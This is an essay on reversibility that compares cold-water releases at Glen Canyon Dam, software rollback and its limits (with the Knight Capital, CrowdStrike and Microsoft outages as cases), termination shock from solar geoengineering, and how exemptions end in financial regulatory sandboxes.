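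The power users' question about cost is fair if the releases have to continue indefinitely. At $25 million a year, ten summers would cost $250 million, and bass would still be coming through the turbines. The case for cold water is much stronger if the releases are needed only until there is a permanent solution. If going without a release in one warm summer raised the chance of a lasting invasion by 20 percentage points, the release would be worth $25 million as long as such an invasion would do more than $125 million of damage, counting decades of control work and the loss of the chub. Nobody has a reliable figure for either, but the bureau's view that an invasion would probably be permanent is a strong reason to pay for a few more summers of releases.

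### Low water and worn pipes

Drought makes cold-water releases both more necessary and more expensive. When the lake is low, the turbines draw in warmer water and more bass, and the utilities find it harder to give up any of the remaining hydropower.

In May 2026 Lake Powell was about 24% full, and the bureau expected the spring and early summer inflow to be 13% of average. The surface was 3,526 feet above sea level, only 36 feet above the lowest level at which the turbines can run. The bureau cut the year's release to 6 million acre-feet (an acre-foot is about 1,230 cubic metres) and brought in water from upstream reservoirs, because the turbines could otherwise draw in air and be damaged (Fortune, 2026).

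A smaller annual release leaves less water for floods. Spread evenly, 6 million acre-feet a year is 500,000 acre-feet a month, or a steady flow of about 8,400 cfs. The table shows what different floods would leave for the rest of a 30-day month. It ignores the time operators need to raise and lower the flow.

| Flood | Water used | Share of the month's water | Average flow for the rest of the month |
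| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 32,400 cfs for 12 hours | 32,000 acre-feet | 6% | 8,000 cfs |
| 32,400 cfs for 27 hours | 72,000 acre-feet | 14% | 7,500 cfs |
| 39,500 cfs for 72 hours, as in 2023 | 235,000 acre-feet | 47% | 4,900 cfs |

Participants in the April meeting warned that flows below 6,000–8,000 cfs would greatly increase the danger to rafts and the need for rescues. The bureau could repeat the 2023 flood by borrowing water from other months, but those months were short too. The 12-hour flood would have fitted fairly easily within the available water, so the shortage alone does not explain why the department rejected it.

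Both kinds of release also depend on the dam's four outlet pipes, which engineers designed for occasional use. After the 2023 experimental flood, inspectors found that the pipes had been damaged by cavitation, in which bubbles form in fast-moving water and wear away the steel as they collapse against it. The risk is greater when the lake is low. Contractors relined the pipes as part of the work on the dam that prevented an experimental flood from being held in spring 2025.

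If the lake fell below the turbine intakes, these pipes would be the only way to send water downstream to the Grand Canyon and the states beyond it. In 2024 the bureau's engineers advised against relying on them alone for long periods. Managers therefore have a good reason to limit their use of the pipes, even in years when sand is plentiful or the river is warm.

A structure that let the turbines draw colder water would avoid much of this conflict, because the dam could cool the river and generate electricity with the same water. The agencies are studying such structures, along with barriers to keep bass away from the intakes, but have not started building any. The U.S. Department of the Interior's *Interior Department Finalizes Plans for 2027-2028 Colorado River Operations* (2026) announced a ten-year framework for running Lake Powell and Lake Mead, the next large reservoir downstream.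 The 2024 decision that allows cold-water releases against bass applies only to the years up to 2027. If the department makes no such releases next summer either, it will need a new decision before it can resume them.

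## Rollback in software and the changes it cannot undo

Rollback means returning a software system, which may include an AI model, to an earlier version or setting. Engineers can often do this within minutes when a new version goes wrong. Some software companies release new versions of a program 20 times a day, whereas operators at Glen Canyon have released nine experimental floods in 30 years. A stored program doesn't rust like a waste package or close up like a salt gallery, so engineers can keep the earlier version for years at almost no cost. But restoring it does not reverse what the newer version has already done to stored data, other machines and people.

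### How engineers take back a release

Suppose an online shop is about to release a new checkout page. Its engineers first save the current version and its settings. If the new page has a fault, they can restore the saved version while they fix it. Without that copy, customers would keep getting errors until the engineers had found the fault and released a repaired version.

The engineers then send the new page to a small share of customers. They call this canarying, after the birds that miners took underground to warn them of gas. Google's *Canarying Releases*, a chapter from the company's workbook on running online services, gives the example of a new version that fails on 20% of requests. Sending it only 5% of the traffic cuts the share of all requests that fail from 20% to 1%. Engineers have to measure these customers separately and compare them with those who still have the old page,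 because an overall error rate of 1% can look like ordinary noise.

Brooker (2022) points out that gradual release limits the damage from a fault but does not make the fault less likely. It limits the damage only if engineers wait between steps and check for problems. Davidovich and Chamley report in *Canary analysis* that Waze, the navigation app company, estimates that canarying can prevent a quarter of its incidents. Davidovich works at Waze, so this is the company's assessment of its own practice.

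Some companies run two complete copies of a service side by side. Engineers install the new version on one copy while customers use the other, then redirect traffic to the new version. To undo the change, they redirect traffic back. This takes twice the computing resources, although AWS, Amazon's cloud business, notes that its customers can rent the second copy just for the changeover. The old copy usually stays ready only for a set period. AWS's *Build safe and resilient deployment pipelines for Amazon ECS* describes an immediate return during that period. Afterwards, engineers have to restart the old version, which takes longer.

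A feature switch is a setting that turns one part of a program on or off while the program runs. If a release contains ten new features and one misbehaves, engineers can turn that one off and keep the other nine. *Google SRE工作手册* (Beyer, Murphy and colleagues, 2020), the Chinese edition of Google's workbook, recommends these switches because they separate turning a feature on from installing its code. But unused code can stay in the program for years.

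Engineers can also automate the rollback. Monitoring software compares the error rates of the two groups, then stops the release and restores the old version if the new one does much worse. Unlike the delta smelt trigger, this one starts the rollback itself, so *a* no longer depends on a manager's willingness to admit a mistake. But someone still has to choose the threshold. Faults get through if it is too loose, and Google warns that operators may start to ignore the check or turn it off if it is too strict.

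### The arithmetic of small releases

If a fault makes a share *r* of requests fail, the chance of seeing no failure in *n* requests is

(1 − *r*)^*n*

If a fault affects one request in 10,000, a canary release that handles about 30,000 requests has a 95% chance of showing at least one failure. As a rule of thumb, the number of requests needed for that chance is 3 divided by the failure rate. The same calculation gives the number of patients a drug trial needs to reveal a rare side effect.

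The table shows how long this takes if 5% of the traffic goes to the new version.

| Requests that fail | Requests needed | Busy service (1,000 requests a second) | Small service (1 request a second) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 6 seconds | 100 minutes |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 10 minutes | 7 days |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 3 million | 17 hours | Almost 2 years |

In the busy service, the one-in-10,000 fault would cause about three failures during the ten-minute test. It would cause about 60 in the same time if the company released the new version to everyone.

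One failure is enough to reveal a fault in the new version only if the old version never fails. If the old version fails once in 1,000 requests and the new one adds one failure in 10,000, engineers would expect 30 failures from the old version and 33 from the new in 30,000 requests each. Chance could easily shift either number by five or six. Telling the two versions apart would take more than a million requests, if the engineers accept a 5% chance of a false alarm and a 5% chance of missing the fault.

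The formula also assumes that every request has the same chance of failing. Some faults appear only under heavy load, on particular hardware or with an unusual input. If those conditions are absent during the test, *r* is zero and a longer test of the same kind won't help. Other faults build up slowly, as when a program uses a little more memory every hour until it runs out. A program that saves the wrong price may report no errors. Brooker notes that gradual release relies on problems becoming visible soon after each step, and these slow or silent faults do not show up that soon.

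### Why data is harder to reverse than code

The usual obstacle to rollback at Amazon is a change in how programs store or exchange data, according to AWS's *Ensuring rollback safety during deployments*. If a new version starts compressing the files it saves, the old version cannot read them. Changing a single number can also make rollback unsafe. Two servers might signal each other every five seconds to show that they are working. If an update makes one of them wait ten seconds, the other treats it as failed and closes the connection. Both versions work on their own, but they can't run together, so neither the update nor its reversal is safe.

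Engineers can avoid most of these problems by changing the data in stages. Suppose the shop stores each customer's full name in one database field and wants to split it into a first name and a surname.

| Step | What the engineers do | How to return to the original program |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Add the new form | Create two empty fields beside the old one | Restore the original program, which ignores the new fields |
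| 2. Write to both | Save every new or changed name in both forms | Restore the original program |
| 3. Copy old records | Fill in the new fields for existing customers | Restore the original program |
| 4. Move readers | Make the program read the new fields, while still writing to both | Restore the original program (last simple return) |
| 5. Stop writing the old form | Save names only in the new fields | First copy every name saved since this step back into the old field |
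| 6. Delete the old form | Remove the old field | Rebuild the whole field from the new data or a backup |

Up to step 4, the old field is complete and current. After step 5, it has no entries for new customers, and the number of missing entries grows daily. Rolling back is therefore already difficult before step 6, even though step 6 looks more drastic. In this example, engineers can rebuild the old field by joining the two names. If they had deleted information that the new form does not contain, they would need a backup.

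*Compatibility with multiple versions of the application running at the same time*, a guide for GitLab developers, requires the main stages of a change to go into separate releases. AWS describes a variant in which every server learns to read the new format before any server writes it. Engineers can undo either stage on its own, but they cannot undo both once servers have written data in the new format. Amazon therefore usually waits a few days between the stages and checks that every server has completed the first stage.

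Faulty code can also delete data by itself. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026) describes a February 2026 failure at the internet company Cloudflare. A cleanup program treated an empty value as an instruction to remove everything and withdrew about 1,100 blocks of customers' internet addresses. Engineers reversed the change but also had to restore the lost settings, and the outage lasted six hours. Cloudflare has promised to redesign its rollback process.

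### What no rollback reaches

Some effects leave the system altogether, and restoring old code or data does not bring them back:

- Someone who has received a mistaken email has probably read it, and the sender can only send a correction.
- A company that has paid the wrong person needs the recipient, a bank or a court to return the money.
- After a leak, a company can replace passwords, but it cannot make medical records secret again.
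- Deleted data is gone unless a backup exists and works, and even a good backup lacks whatever arrived after someone made it.

Outages can also injure people, and restoring the service does not undo the injuries. Okunytė (2026), in *Microsoft outage blocks chlorine warnings, sending hotel guests to hospital*, reports that a German theme park hotel did not receive warnings about chlorine during a Microsoft outage in November 2026, and 15 guests were injured.

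Engineers can sometimes postpone the irreversible step. A program can mark a record as deleted and erase it a month later, or hold a large payment overnight. This gives people time to notice a mistake, but customers have to wait for their money, and personal data stays on the company's computers longer.

### Knight Capital's old code

Knight Capital was a US broker whose trading made up about 10% of the volume in American shares. On 1 August 2012 it lost more than $460 million after a faulty release. The details come from the SEC's *Order Instituting Administrative and Cease-and-Desist Proceedings* (2013). (The SEC is the US financial markets regulator, and Knight settled the case without admitting or denying its findings.)

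Knight had written new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme for small investors, which started that day. The code reused a setting that had once switched on a function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. In 2005 Knight moved the counter Power Peg used to detect when an order was complete, and did not test the function again.

From 27 July, Knight installed the new code on its eight order-routing servers in stages. A technician missed one server, and nobody checked. The staging probably could not have revealed the mistake, because the orders that used the setting did not arrive until 1 August. When they did, the missed server ran Power Peg, which kept buying and selling because it received no signal to stop.

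While looking for the cause, staff removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly. Incoming orders still carried the setting, so those servers started running Power Peg too. In about 45 minutes, Knight turned 212 customer orders into more than four million trades.

The old code was a bad fallback because the rest of the system had changed. To go back to it safely, Knight would also have had to stop accepting the new orders. Disconnecting the servers from the market would have stopped the losses even before anyone understood the cause, but Knight had no procedure for deciding when to do that. From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system had also sent staff 97 emails containing the words "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not set them up as alerts, and nobody acted on them before the market opened at 9:30.

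Knight therefore failed at all three steps of noticing, deciding and undoing. It later paid a $12 million penalty, according to the SEC (2013). A second technician comparing the eight servers would probably have prevented the loss.

### CrowdStrike's 78 minutes

CrowdStrike sells security software that runs deep inside Windows. On 19 July 2024 at 04:09 UTC, it sent out an update that made computers crash, and it withdrew the update at 05:27, according to CrowdStrike's *Preliminary Post Incident Review (PIR)* (2024). Microsoft's *Helping our customers through the CrowdStrike outage* (2024) estimates that the update had reached about 8.5 million Windows devices by then.

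Withdrawing the update protected computers that had not yet received it. GeekWire's *CrowdStrike outage hits 8.5M Windows devices* explains that repairing a crashed computer meant starting it in safe mode, a reduced form of Windows, and deleting the faulty file. Staff had to do this by hand on each computer unless they could automate it. About 99% of CrowdStrike's Windows installations were back online by 29 July, ten days later.

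CrowdStrike's *External Technical Root Cause Analysis* (2024) traces the crash to an update that required the software to check a 21st item in a list, when the software supplied only 20. Four earlier updates of the same type had worked, but they accepted anything in the 21st position, so the software never had to look there and their success gave no evidence about the fault.

CrowdStrike already released new versions of its main software gradually, and customers could choose to stay one or two versions behind. Neither safeguard applied to the smaller, more frequent updates that describe new methods of attack, which CrowdStrike wanted to deliver quickly because attackers can exploit a delay. But the faulty update crashed computers soon after it arrived, so releasing it to a small group first and pausing even briefly would probably have revealed the problem. If CrowdStrike had started with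 1% of the affected devices and stopped there, about 85,000 would have crashed. It has since introduced gradual release for these updates too, given customers more control over them and promised to test rollback.

### A fault that waited three months

Microsoft's outage of 12 and 13 November 2026 disrupted email and many other services for almost 24 hours. Constantin (2026), in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug*, reports that it affected 74 countries. In July, Microsoft had installed a Windows fix on the servers that connect customers to its email service, and the fix worked for more than three months. But under heavy load it could freeze newer servers with many processor cores, and Microsoft had tested it on machines with fewer cores, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026).

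Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that together exposed the fault: planned maintenance had reduced capacity (the preliminary report had attributed this to an unrelated fault), traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to the same servers, and North American demand was at its peak. As servers froze, an automatic safety system moved their traffic to healthy ones, which then froze too. More than 80% of the servers stopped responding in under two hours.

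Microsoft's usual rollback tools did not help because the faulty change was months old. Engineers began restoring the earlier code at 07:20 UTC on 13 November, 15 hours after the outage started. Webmail was working normally again seven hours later. Recovery was slow partly because waiting traffic overloaded each server as soon as it restarted, so engineers had to bring servers back in batches.

Microsoft's cloud service Azure had a smaller failure that autumn. Monitoring detected it at 20:43 UTC on 30 September, according to Microsoft's *Azure status history*. Engineers tried several other remedies before they began rolling back the responsible change at 01:15, and the service had recovered an hour later. Rollback worked in both cases, but finding the change to reverse took much longer than noticing the problem. Reversing a change doesn't always help. In 2020, according to IT Pro's *Microsoft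 suffers second global outage in a week*, Microsoft admitted that a rollback "did not resolve the incident as expected".

### Practice as upkeep

Google recommends small, frequent releases because engineers can find a faulty change more easily and lose less by rolling the release back. If a release contains 200 changes, they have to search for the faulty one or give up 199 others that may be fine.

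A company that releases every day uses its rollback tools often enough to know whether they work. Amazon also tests the rollback before releasing a change. In a test AWS describes, engineers install the new version on about half the test servers, then on all of them, and then roll back in the same stages, with the servers handling realistic traffic throughout. Amazon learned to copy real conditions closely after failing to catch a fault in a test setup that had only one server per service, so the old and new versions never ran at the same time.

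The ability to roll back software is easier to maintain than the galleries at Stocamine, which were useful to keep open only if someone decided to remove the waste. Software engineers need much of the rollback equipment for ordinary releases, so cutting it would slow their daily work. Practising rollbacks also doesn't wear out a program, whereas the 2023 flood damaged the outlet pipes at Glen Canyon Dam.

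To make rollback possible, companies spend considerable sums on spare computers, monitoring and engineers to maintain code that handles two data formats. Gradual release delays good changes as well as bad ones. Rehearsals can also cause losses. In October 2011, ten months before its larger failure, Knight ran a weekend disaster recovery test. One trading desk went on using the test data when the market opened on Monday, and Knight lost nearly $7.5 million. It added a check for that mistake but did not review its controls more broadly.

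Practising rollback daily gives a company good evidence that it can undo yesterday's release, but weaker evidence that it can undo one from months ago. Engineers have since built other changes on top of the older release, and the second copy of the system it replaced no longer exists. Occasionally rehearsing a rollback to an older version would test this, but would take more work.

Security fixes are also hard to roll back, because doing so restores the weakness they removed. *Incidents in the news* (Hochstein, 2026) lists nine outages that made the news between 12 and 17 November 2026. Wall Street executives and the US National Security Agency (NSA) have reportedly told Congress that work on fixing vulnerabilities caused the outages. Hochstein found explicit reporting of such a link only for the NSA's own outage, so the wider claim is uncertain. But if companies have to install security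 fixes faster, they will have less time to test them on a small share of users. When a fix fails, they may then have to choose between a broken service and one that attackers can break into.

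## Solar geoengineering, where stopping is not undoing

Solar geoengineering is a proposal to cool the Earth by reflecting slightly more sunlight into space. Nobody has yet done it on a scale that would change the climate. In the best-studied method, stratospheric aerosol injection, aircraft would release tiny reflective particles, or a gas that forms them, about 20 kilometres above the ground. Operators could stop such a programme within a day by grounding the aircraft, but this would not return the climate to its earlier state. The greenhouse gases would still be in the air, so the planet would quickly warm towards the temperature it would have reached without the particles.

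### How the particles hide warming

*The Geoengineering Put* (Hartzmark and Shue, 2026) reports that the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo put about 20 million tons of sulphur dioxide into the stratosphere and cooled the planet by about 0.5°C over the next two years. The particles then fell out and the cooling faded. Solar geoengineering operators would therefore have to keep replacing the particles, which Hartzmark and Shue expect to cost a few billion dollars a year at first and $10–20 billion a year at full scale.

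Lee, Visioni and colleagues (2026), in *G6-1.5K-SAI and G6sulfur*, used four climate models to simulate a programme that holds warming near 1.5°C from 2035 to 2084. Each million tonnes of sulphur dioxide injected per year lowered the temperature by about 0.1°C, so offsetting 1°C of warming would take roughly half the amount released by the 1991 Pinatubo eruption, every year. The four models gave similar cooling per tonne, but they represent the particles in similar ways, so this agreement may not mean that the figure is right. They differed on how much warming the programme would have to offset. Operators of a real programme could measure the temperature, but could only estimate what it would have been without the particles.

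Carbon dioxide stays in the air for centuries, and the particles don't remove it or stop it from acidifying the oceans. Hartzmark and Shue call the hidden warming an "ecological debt", which grows as long as the world emits more carbon dioxide than it removes.

### How fast the hidden warming returns

Termination shock is the rapid warming that would follow if large-scale solar geoengineering stopped suddenly. A simple model gives an idea of its speed. Suppose a programme hides *H* degrees of warming, and that after a sudden stop the temperature closes the gap at a rate proportional to what remains of it. The warming that has returned after *t* years is

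*H* × (1 − e^(−*t*/*τ*))

where *τ* is the response time, in which 63% of the gap closes. With 1°C hidden and a response time of four years, the temperature at first rises by 0.25°C a year. Of the hidden warming, 22% returns within one year, 63% within four and 92% within ten.

If operators instead withdrew the cooling steadily over 50 years, the temperature would rise by an average of about 0.02°C a year. The warming would lag slightly behind the withdrawal, so 0.92°C would have returned after 50 years and the remaining 0.08°C would follow later.

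The model leaves out the lifetime of the particles, which would keep reflecting sunlight for months after the last flight. The table adds this effect by assuming that 63% of the particles fall out in the first year.

| Time after a sudden stop | Warming returned, simple model | Warming returned, with particle lifetime |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 months | 6% | 0.7% |
| 1 year | 22% | 8% |
| 4 years | 63% | 52% |
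| 10 years | 92% | 89% |

Including the particles' lifetime makes a large difference in the first months after the stop and very little after ten years. With it included, warming is fastest after almost two years, at about 0.16°C a year.

The model also ignores the deep ocean, which warms very slowly. Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, cite simulations of a sudden change in the Earth's energy balance in which about a quarter of the eventual warming arrived within a year, half within a decade and three quarters within a century. The 1°C in the example is therefore best understood as the part of the warming that returns quickly. Finally, the model assumes that greenhouse gases stop increasing. If emissions continue, the temperature the planet is warming towards rises too.

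### What the climate models found

Jones, Haywood and colleagues (2013), in *The impact of abrupt suspension of solar radiation management*, compared 11 climate models in the same experiment. Carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year from its pre-industrial level, while the modellers dimmed the simulated sun to offset the warming. After 50 years they restored full sunlight all at once and ran the models for another 20 years. When the dimming stopped, the simulated climate was on average 0.12°C warmer than the pre-industrial climate, compared with 1.33°C in runs without dimming.

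After the dimming stopped, all 11 models warmed quickly, with an average response time of 6.3 years. In the simple model, that response time would bring back 15% of the hidden warming in one year and 80% in ten. During the first decade, the planet warmed 4.1 times as fast as in the runs without dimming, and the Arctic warmed at about 2.4°C a decade instead of 0.7°C. The models gave conflicting results on plant growth and on where rainfall would change.

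The experiment deliberately simulated a dimmer sun instead of the particles real operators would use, which take a year or two to fall. In one model, a version with particles had a response time of 8.3 years instead of 6.4. Dimming the sun therefore exaggerates the speed of the shock, but not by much.

A 2018 biodiversity study, summarised in SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?* (2026), calculated how fast species would have to move to stay in the temperatures they are used to. It simulated injecting 5 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year from 2020 to 2070 and then stopping. In the ten years after the stop, species would typically have to move about 10 kilometres a year on land and 13 in the ocean. That is almost three times the speed under the same emissions without geoengineering, and several times faster than animals have been shifting their ranges so far. The researchers chose a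 sudden start and stop to find the upper limit of the danger, so a more careful programme should do less harm.

Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied extreme weather in China in *Impacts of stratospheric aerosol injection geoengineering deployment and termination*. Within three to five years after geoengineering stopped, temperatures and heat extremes rose above their levels in simulations without it. This overshoot is harder to explain than the rebound itself. In most of the models that Jones and colleagues compared, the global temperature stayed slightly below the level without geoengineering, partly because the oceans had absorbed less heat during the programme. The Chinese result may reflect regional patterns or natural swings in the weather.

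Two programmes that meet the same temperature target can leave the climate in different states. Lee, Tilmes and Bednarz (2026), in *Exploring divergent long-term stratospheric aerosol injection scenarios*, ran 150-year simulations with the same temperature targets but different injection sites. Injecting mostly at 15° south slowed the decline of the Atlantic currents that carry warm water north, while injecting mostly at 30° north and south stopped it. An operator who monitored only temperature would not know how strong these currents would be for later generations.

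### The case that the risk is manageable

Parker and Irvine complain that researchers had studied how bad a termination shock would be but rarely asked how likely it was. They argue that a shock requires a large amount of cooling to stop suddenly and stay stopped for many months.

They take 0.2°C of extra warming per decade as a possible limit. Since about half the eventual warming arrives in the first decade, they estimate that operators could abruptly stop a programme providing up to about 0.4°C of cooling without exceeding that limit. Cooling of a few tenths of a degree could still be useful. The difference between 1.5°C and 2°C of global warming, for example, matters for coral reefs, heatwaves and tropical farming.

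If a larger programme stopped, the particles would fall slowly enough to leave time to restart it. About 92% of them would remain after a month, and more than half after eight months. SRM360 cites a simulation in which a one-year interruption reduced a large programme's cooling by 20%, but the cooling soon recovered. The simple model that includes particle lifetime gives a similar peak loss of about 16%.

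Restarting also requires equipment. A large programme would need hundreds of aircraft, probably spread over many airfields, so a single earthquake or attack is unlikely to disable them all. Other countries could keep spare aircraft or run their own programmes. Parker and Irvine assume $50 billion for the initial equipment and $12.5 billion a year to operate it. On their figures, continuing would cost over 1% of the remaining output of the 20 largest economies only if the world economy shrank by more than 90%. For comparison, the Second World War reduced Europe's output by 21%.

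They also expect governments to have a strong motive to continue. Most opponents of geoengineering would probably prefer a gradual exit, just as people who opposed building a nuclear power station usually want it decommissioned safely, not melting down. A government that wanted a sudden stop could not impose one as long as other countries were able and willing to keep flying.

### War, opposition and compound disasters

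The cost calculation shows that a damaged economy could afford the flights, but not that governments at war would organise them. Hartzmark and Shue suggest that political opposition strong enough to halt a programme would also hinder restarting it. They add that the world might lack both the capacity and the will to restart it after a catastrophe.

Hartzmark and Shue's economic model assumes a 0.5% chance each year that a programme suddenly ends for good. At that rate, the chance of a sudden stop is 22% over 50 years and 39% over 100. Nobody knows the true rate, but a small annual risk adds up over a programme that has to run for generations. Still, they find that people are better off with geoengineering in their main scenario, because it prevents decades of climate damage before the warming it masks becomes large. Geoengineering can leave people worse off if stops are very likely and do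 serious damage even at moderate levels of carbon dioxide.

A nuclear war or an extreme pandemic could disable every country's programme at once. Parker and Irvine concede that spare aircraft would not help then, and that rapid warming would make it harder for survivors to recover. They cite Baum and colleagues (2013), who argued that such a "double catastrophe" could conceivably threaten human survival. Parker and Irvine respond that farming and health care would also collapse in a disaster of that size. That is true, but governments can still choose not to depend on geoengineering, which is not an option with farming.

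One country may also be able to force a partial stop. Jones, Haywood and colleagues (2026), in *Efficacy assessment of Stratospheric Aerosol Scrubbing as a Counter Climate Intervention strategy*, simulated an opponent who injects calcite, a chalky mineral, to make the reflective particles in the layer clump together and fall sooner. This reduced the layer's effect on sunlight by 30–40%. The opponent would need millions of tonnes of calcite, which would work best if released close to the original injections, and the operators could respond by injecting more sulphur. In one simulation with smaller calcite grains, the layer blocked more sunlight instead of less. The method looks unreliable as a weapon, but it weakens the claim that nobody could end the cooling alone.

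Where that claim holds, it creates a problem of fairness. Parker and Irvine acknowledge that poor countries harmed by a programme might be unable to stop it, and that the world could keep using geoengineering for fear of a shock, even after discovering serious side effects.

Their argument also depends on governments maintaining the spare capacity. They think it would be absurdly reckless not to, but cite the floods in New Orleans and the Fukushima accident as cases where people did not take enough precautions. Spare aircraft would be as easy to cut from a budget as the upkeep of the galleries at Stocamine, and nobody would notice the loss until the aircraft were needed.

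### The comparison with cleaner shipping fuel

In January 2020 an international rule cut the maximum sulphur content of most ships' fuel from 3.5% to 0.5%. Sulphur pollution from ships makes low clouds brighter, so the old fuel had been unintentionally cooling the planet. New Consensus' *Potential risk of Stratospheric Aerosol Injection (SAI)* treats the rule as a real-world example of what happens when reflective pollution falls abruptly. *Impacts of Stratospheric Aerosol Injection on Renewable Energy Systems* (2025) notes more generally that emission cuts intended to improve air quality have contributed to warming.

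Researchers disagree about whether the change in shipping fuel was large enough to count as a termination shock. Yuan and colleagues (2024) called it an inadvertent termination shock. They estimated that it added 0.2 watts of heating per square metre, averaged over the ocean, and could at least double the rate of warming in the 2020s compared with the rate since 1980. Jordan and Henry (2024), using a British climate model, found that the fuel change would make the 2020s only about 0.05°C warmer on average.

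The planet has warmed by roughly 0.2°C per decade since 1980, so doubling that rate would add about another 0.2°C, the limit Parker and Irvine use. An extra 0.05°C would be well below that limit. The temperature record can't easily show which estimate is right, because natural year-to-year variation is larger than either effect. The rule would be a small termination shock under the higher estimate and a modest, permanent loss of cooling under the lower one.

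Either way, the switch to cleaner fuel is an imperfect guide to a large geoengineering programme. Particles near the surface last only days, so their cooling ended almost immediately, leaving no time to restart the emissions first. But the particles had been hiding far less warming than the 1°C in the example above. The case is good evidence that pollution can hide warming, but we can't infer much from it about how bad the end of a large programme would be.

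### Preparing a gradual exit

The danger of a sudden stop grows with the amount of warming that a programme offsets. Suppose greenhouse gases keep warming the planet by 0.2°C per decade and a programme offsets all of it. The table shows the simple model's results for a sudden stop, and how long operators would need to withdraw the cooling at 0.2°C per decade instead. Parker and Irvine take that withdrawal rate from the fastest warming in an optimistic emissions scenario.

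| Years of operation | Hidden warming | Returned within ten years of a sudden stop | Length of a gradual phase-out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.2°C | 0.18°C | 10 years |
| 25 | 0.5°C | 0.46°C | 25 years |
| 50 | 1.0°C | 0.92°C | 50 years |
| 75 | 1.5°C | 1.38°C | 75 years |

In this example, the phase-out takes as long as the programme has run. The table also assumes that greenhouse warming has ended before the phase-out begins. If that warming continued at 0.2°C per decade, the planet would warm by about 0.4°C per decade during the phase-out. A gradual phase-out therefore depends on cutting emissions, removing carbon dioxide from the air, or both.

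Removing carbon dioxide would be slow even with much better technology. Hartzmark and Shue imagine a breakthrough that removes 15 billion tonnes a year at almost no cost. In their model, geoengineering begins when the concentration reaches 512 parts per million (ppm). If it had risen to 600 ppm before the breakthrough, returning to 512 would take about 46 years, even with no further emissions. Oceans and forests could shorten this by absorbing carbon dioxide, which the model omits. But in the model, cheap removal could also encourage more emissions, prolonging the need for geoengineering.

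Stardust, a company with a commercial interest because it is developing particles for solar geoengineering, has proposed its own rules for stopping safely. *A proposal for the safety and controllability requirements* (Waxman, Spector and colleagues, 2026) calls for any system to allow both a rapid and a gradual shutdown. In a rapid shutdown, most of the cooling would disappear within a year and nearly all within about five years. A gradual shutdown would take from several years to a decade.

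Both would be useful, because operators may need to get rid of particles that turn out to be harmful. But a decade is too short for a large programme. Withdrawing 1°C of cooling in ten years would warm the planet at around 1°C per decade, twice the peak rate that Parker and Irvine give for a scenario of very high emissions. By their slower standard, a ten-year phase-out suits a programme that offsets about 0.2°C of warming. The choice of particle involves a similar trade-off, because particles that fall out of the air quickly make it easier to end a harmful programme but leave less time to restart one that has stopped by accident.

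Stopping is easiest at the beginning of a programme. In the table's example, a programme would take 20 years to reach the 0.4°C of cooling that operators could end abruptly. Parker and Irvine hope that careful monitoring during this period would reveal any side effect worse than a termination shock. Waxman and colleagues are less confident about regional effects, which natural variation could hide for years or decades.

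This is an unusually severe case of Collingridge's dilemma. The chance of noticing a fault (*d*) starts low and rises as the effects grow, while the chance that a quick stop would work (*f*) starts high and falls. Before the cooling passes a few tenths of a degree, governments would have to agree on how fast to withdraw, the emissions cuts that make withdrawal possible, the spare aircraft, and who can order a phase-out. While the cooling is below that level, a government that cannot get acceptable terms can demand an immediate stop without risking a termination shock.

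## Regulatory sandboxes and the end of their exemptions

A regulatory sandbox lets chosen firms test a new product for a limited time under supervision, often with some rules relaxed. The aim is to keep the product at an early stage, when it is easier to stop, just as solar geoengineering is easiest to stop while it is masking only a little warming. The UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms, announced the first sandbox in 2015, and Hellmann, Montag and Vulkan (2022) counted 73 in 57 countries by 2021. Any exemption ends on a set date unless someone acts to extend it, and the firm must then follow the ordinary rules.

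### How a test runs

Regulators usually set up sandboxes because they fear that unclear rules keep good products off the market. The Monetary Authority of Singapore's *FinTech Regulatory Sandbox Guidelines* (2016) make this argument: a firm that can't tell whether a new service is legal may decide not to offer it. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017) describes how the British version works:

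1. A firm applies. It must show that its product is new, would benefit consumers, needs a sandbox and is ready to test.
2. A case officer helps the firm design the test. The FCA usually grants a restricted authorisation, a licence to do business only up to the volumes in the test plan. It can also waive rules, give individual guidance or promise not to take enforcement action.
3. The firm adopts safeguards, including an exit plan for closing the test at any point with as little harm to customers as possible.
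4. It offers the product to real customers, normally for up to six months.
5. It submits a final report and leaves the sandbox. If it wants to continue, it can apply for a full licence.

Some safeguards prepare for a failed test. One firm promised customers it would sell their home within 90 days or lend them 95% of its value interest-free, and the FCA made the firm hold extra capital so it could keep that promise. Other safeguards delay the step that would be hard to undo. In a test of automated financial advice, customers received their report immediately, but the firm told them not to act on it until a qualified adviser had approved it.

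Some sandboxes give firms advice without exempting them from any rules. The UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, runs one of this kind. When a test there ends, the firm stops receiving advice but has no exemption to lose, so there is little to undo.

As in small drug trials, limits on the number of customers and the length of the test reduce the damage a bad product can do but also lower *d*, the chance of noticing the fault. Six months is short for some financial products. One firm in the FCA's sandbox let customers write a digital will, and a mistake in a will may not be noticed until the customer dies.

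### Four ways for an exemption to end

A firm whose test succeeds may get a full licence. Most of the firms that tested under a restricted authorisation in the first year of the FCA's sandbox went on to get one. The regulator can also extend the test, change the general rule so that nobody needs the exemption, or let the exemption end. If the exemption ends, the firm must comply with the ordinary rules or close the service.

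In *Exit from a Sandbox and Next Steps*, Didenko (2019) compares how several jurisdictions end sandbox exemptions. Arizona allows a firm up to one extra year to obtain a licence but requires a progress report every three months. Dutch regulators can let an arrangement stay in force indefinitely, or adapt the rule for everyone. In Malaysia, a firm whose approval the central bank revokes must carry out its exit plan, tell customers about their rights, compensate those who lost money because of the test and dispose of their personal data. It then has 30 days to report what it has done.

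Exemptions end by default under a Missouri statute reproduced by Counsel Stack. A test lasts 24 months, and at least 45 days before the end, the firm must either announce that it is leaving or ask for an extension. If it does neither, the test ends on schedule. Each extension lasts at most 12 months, and the total cannot exceed seven years. A firm whose customers need continuing service may keep serving them after the test, but the state will again enforce the rules it had waived.

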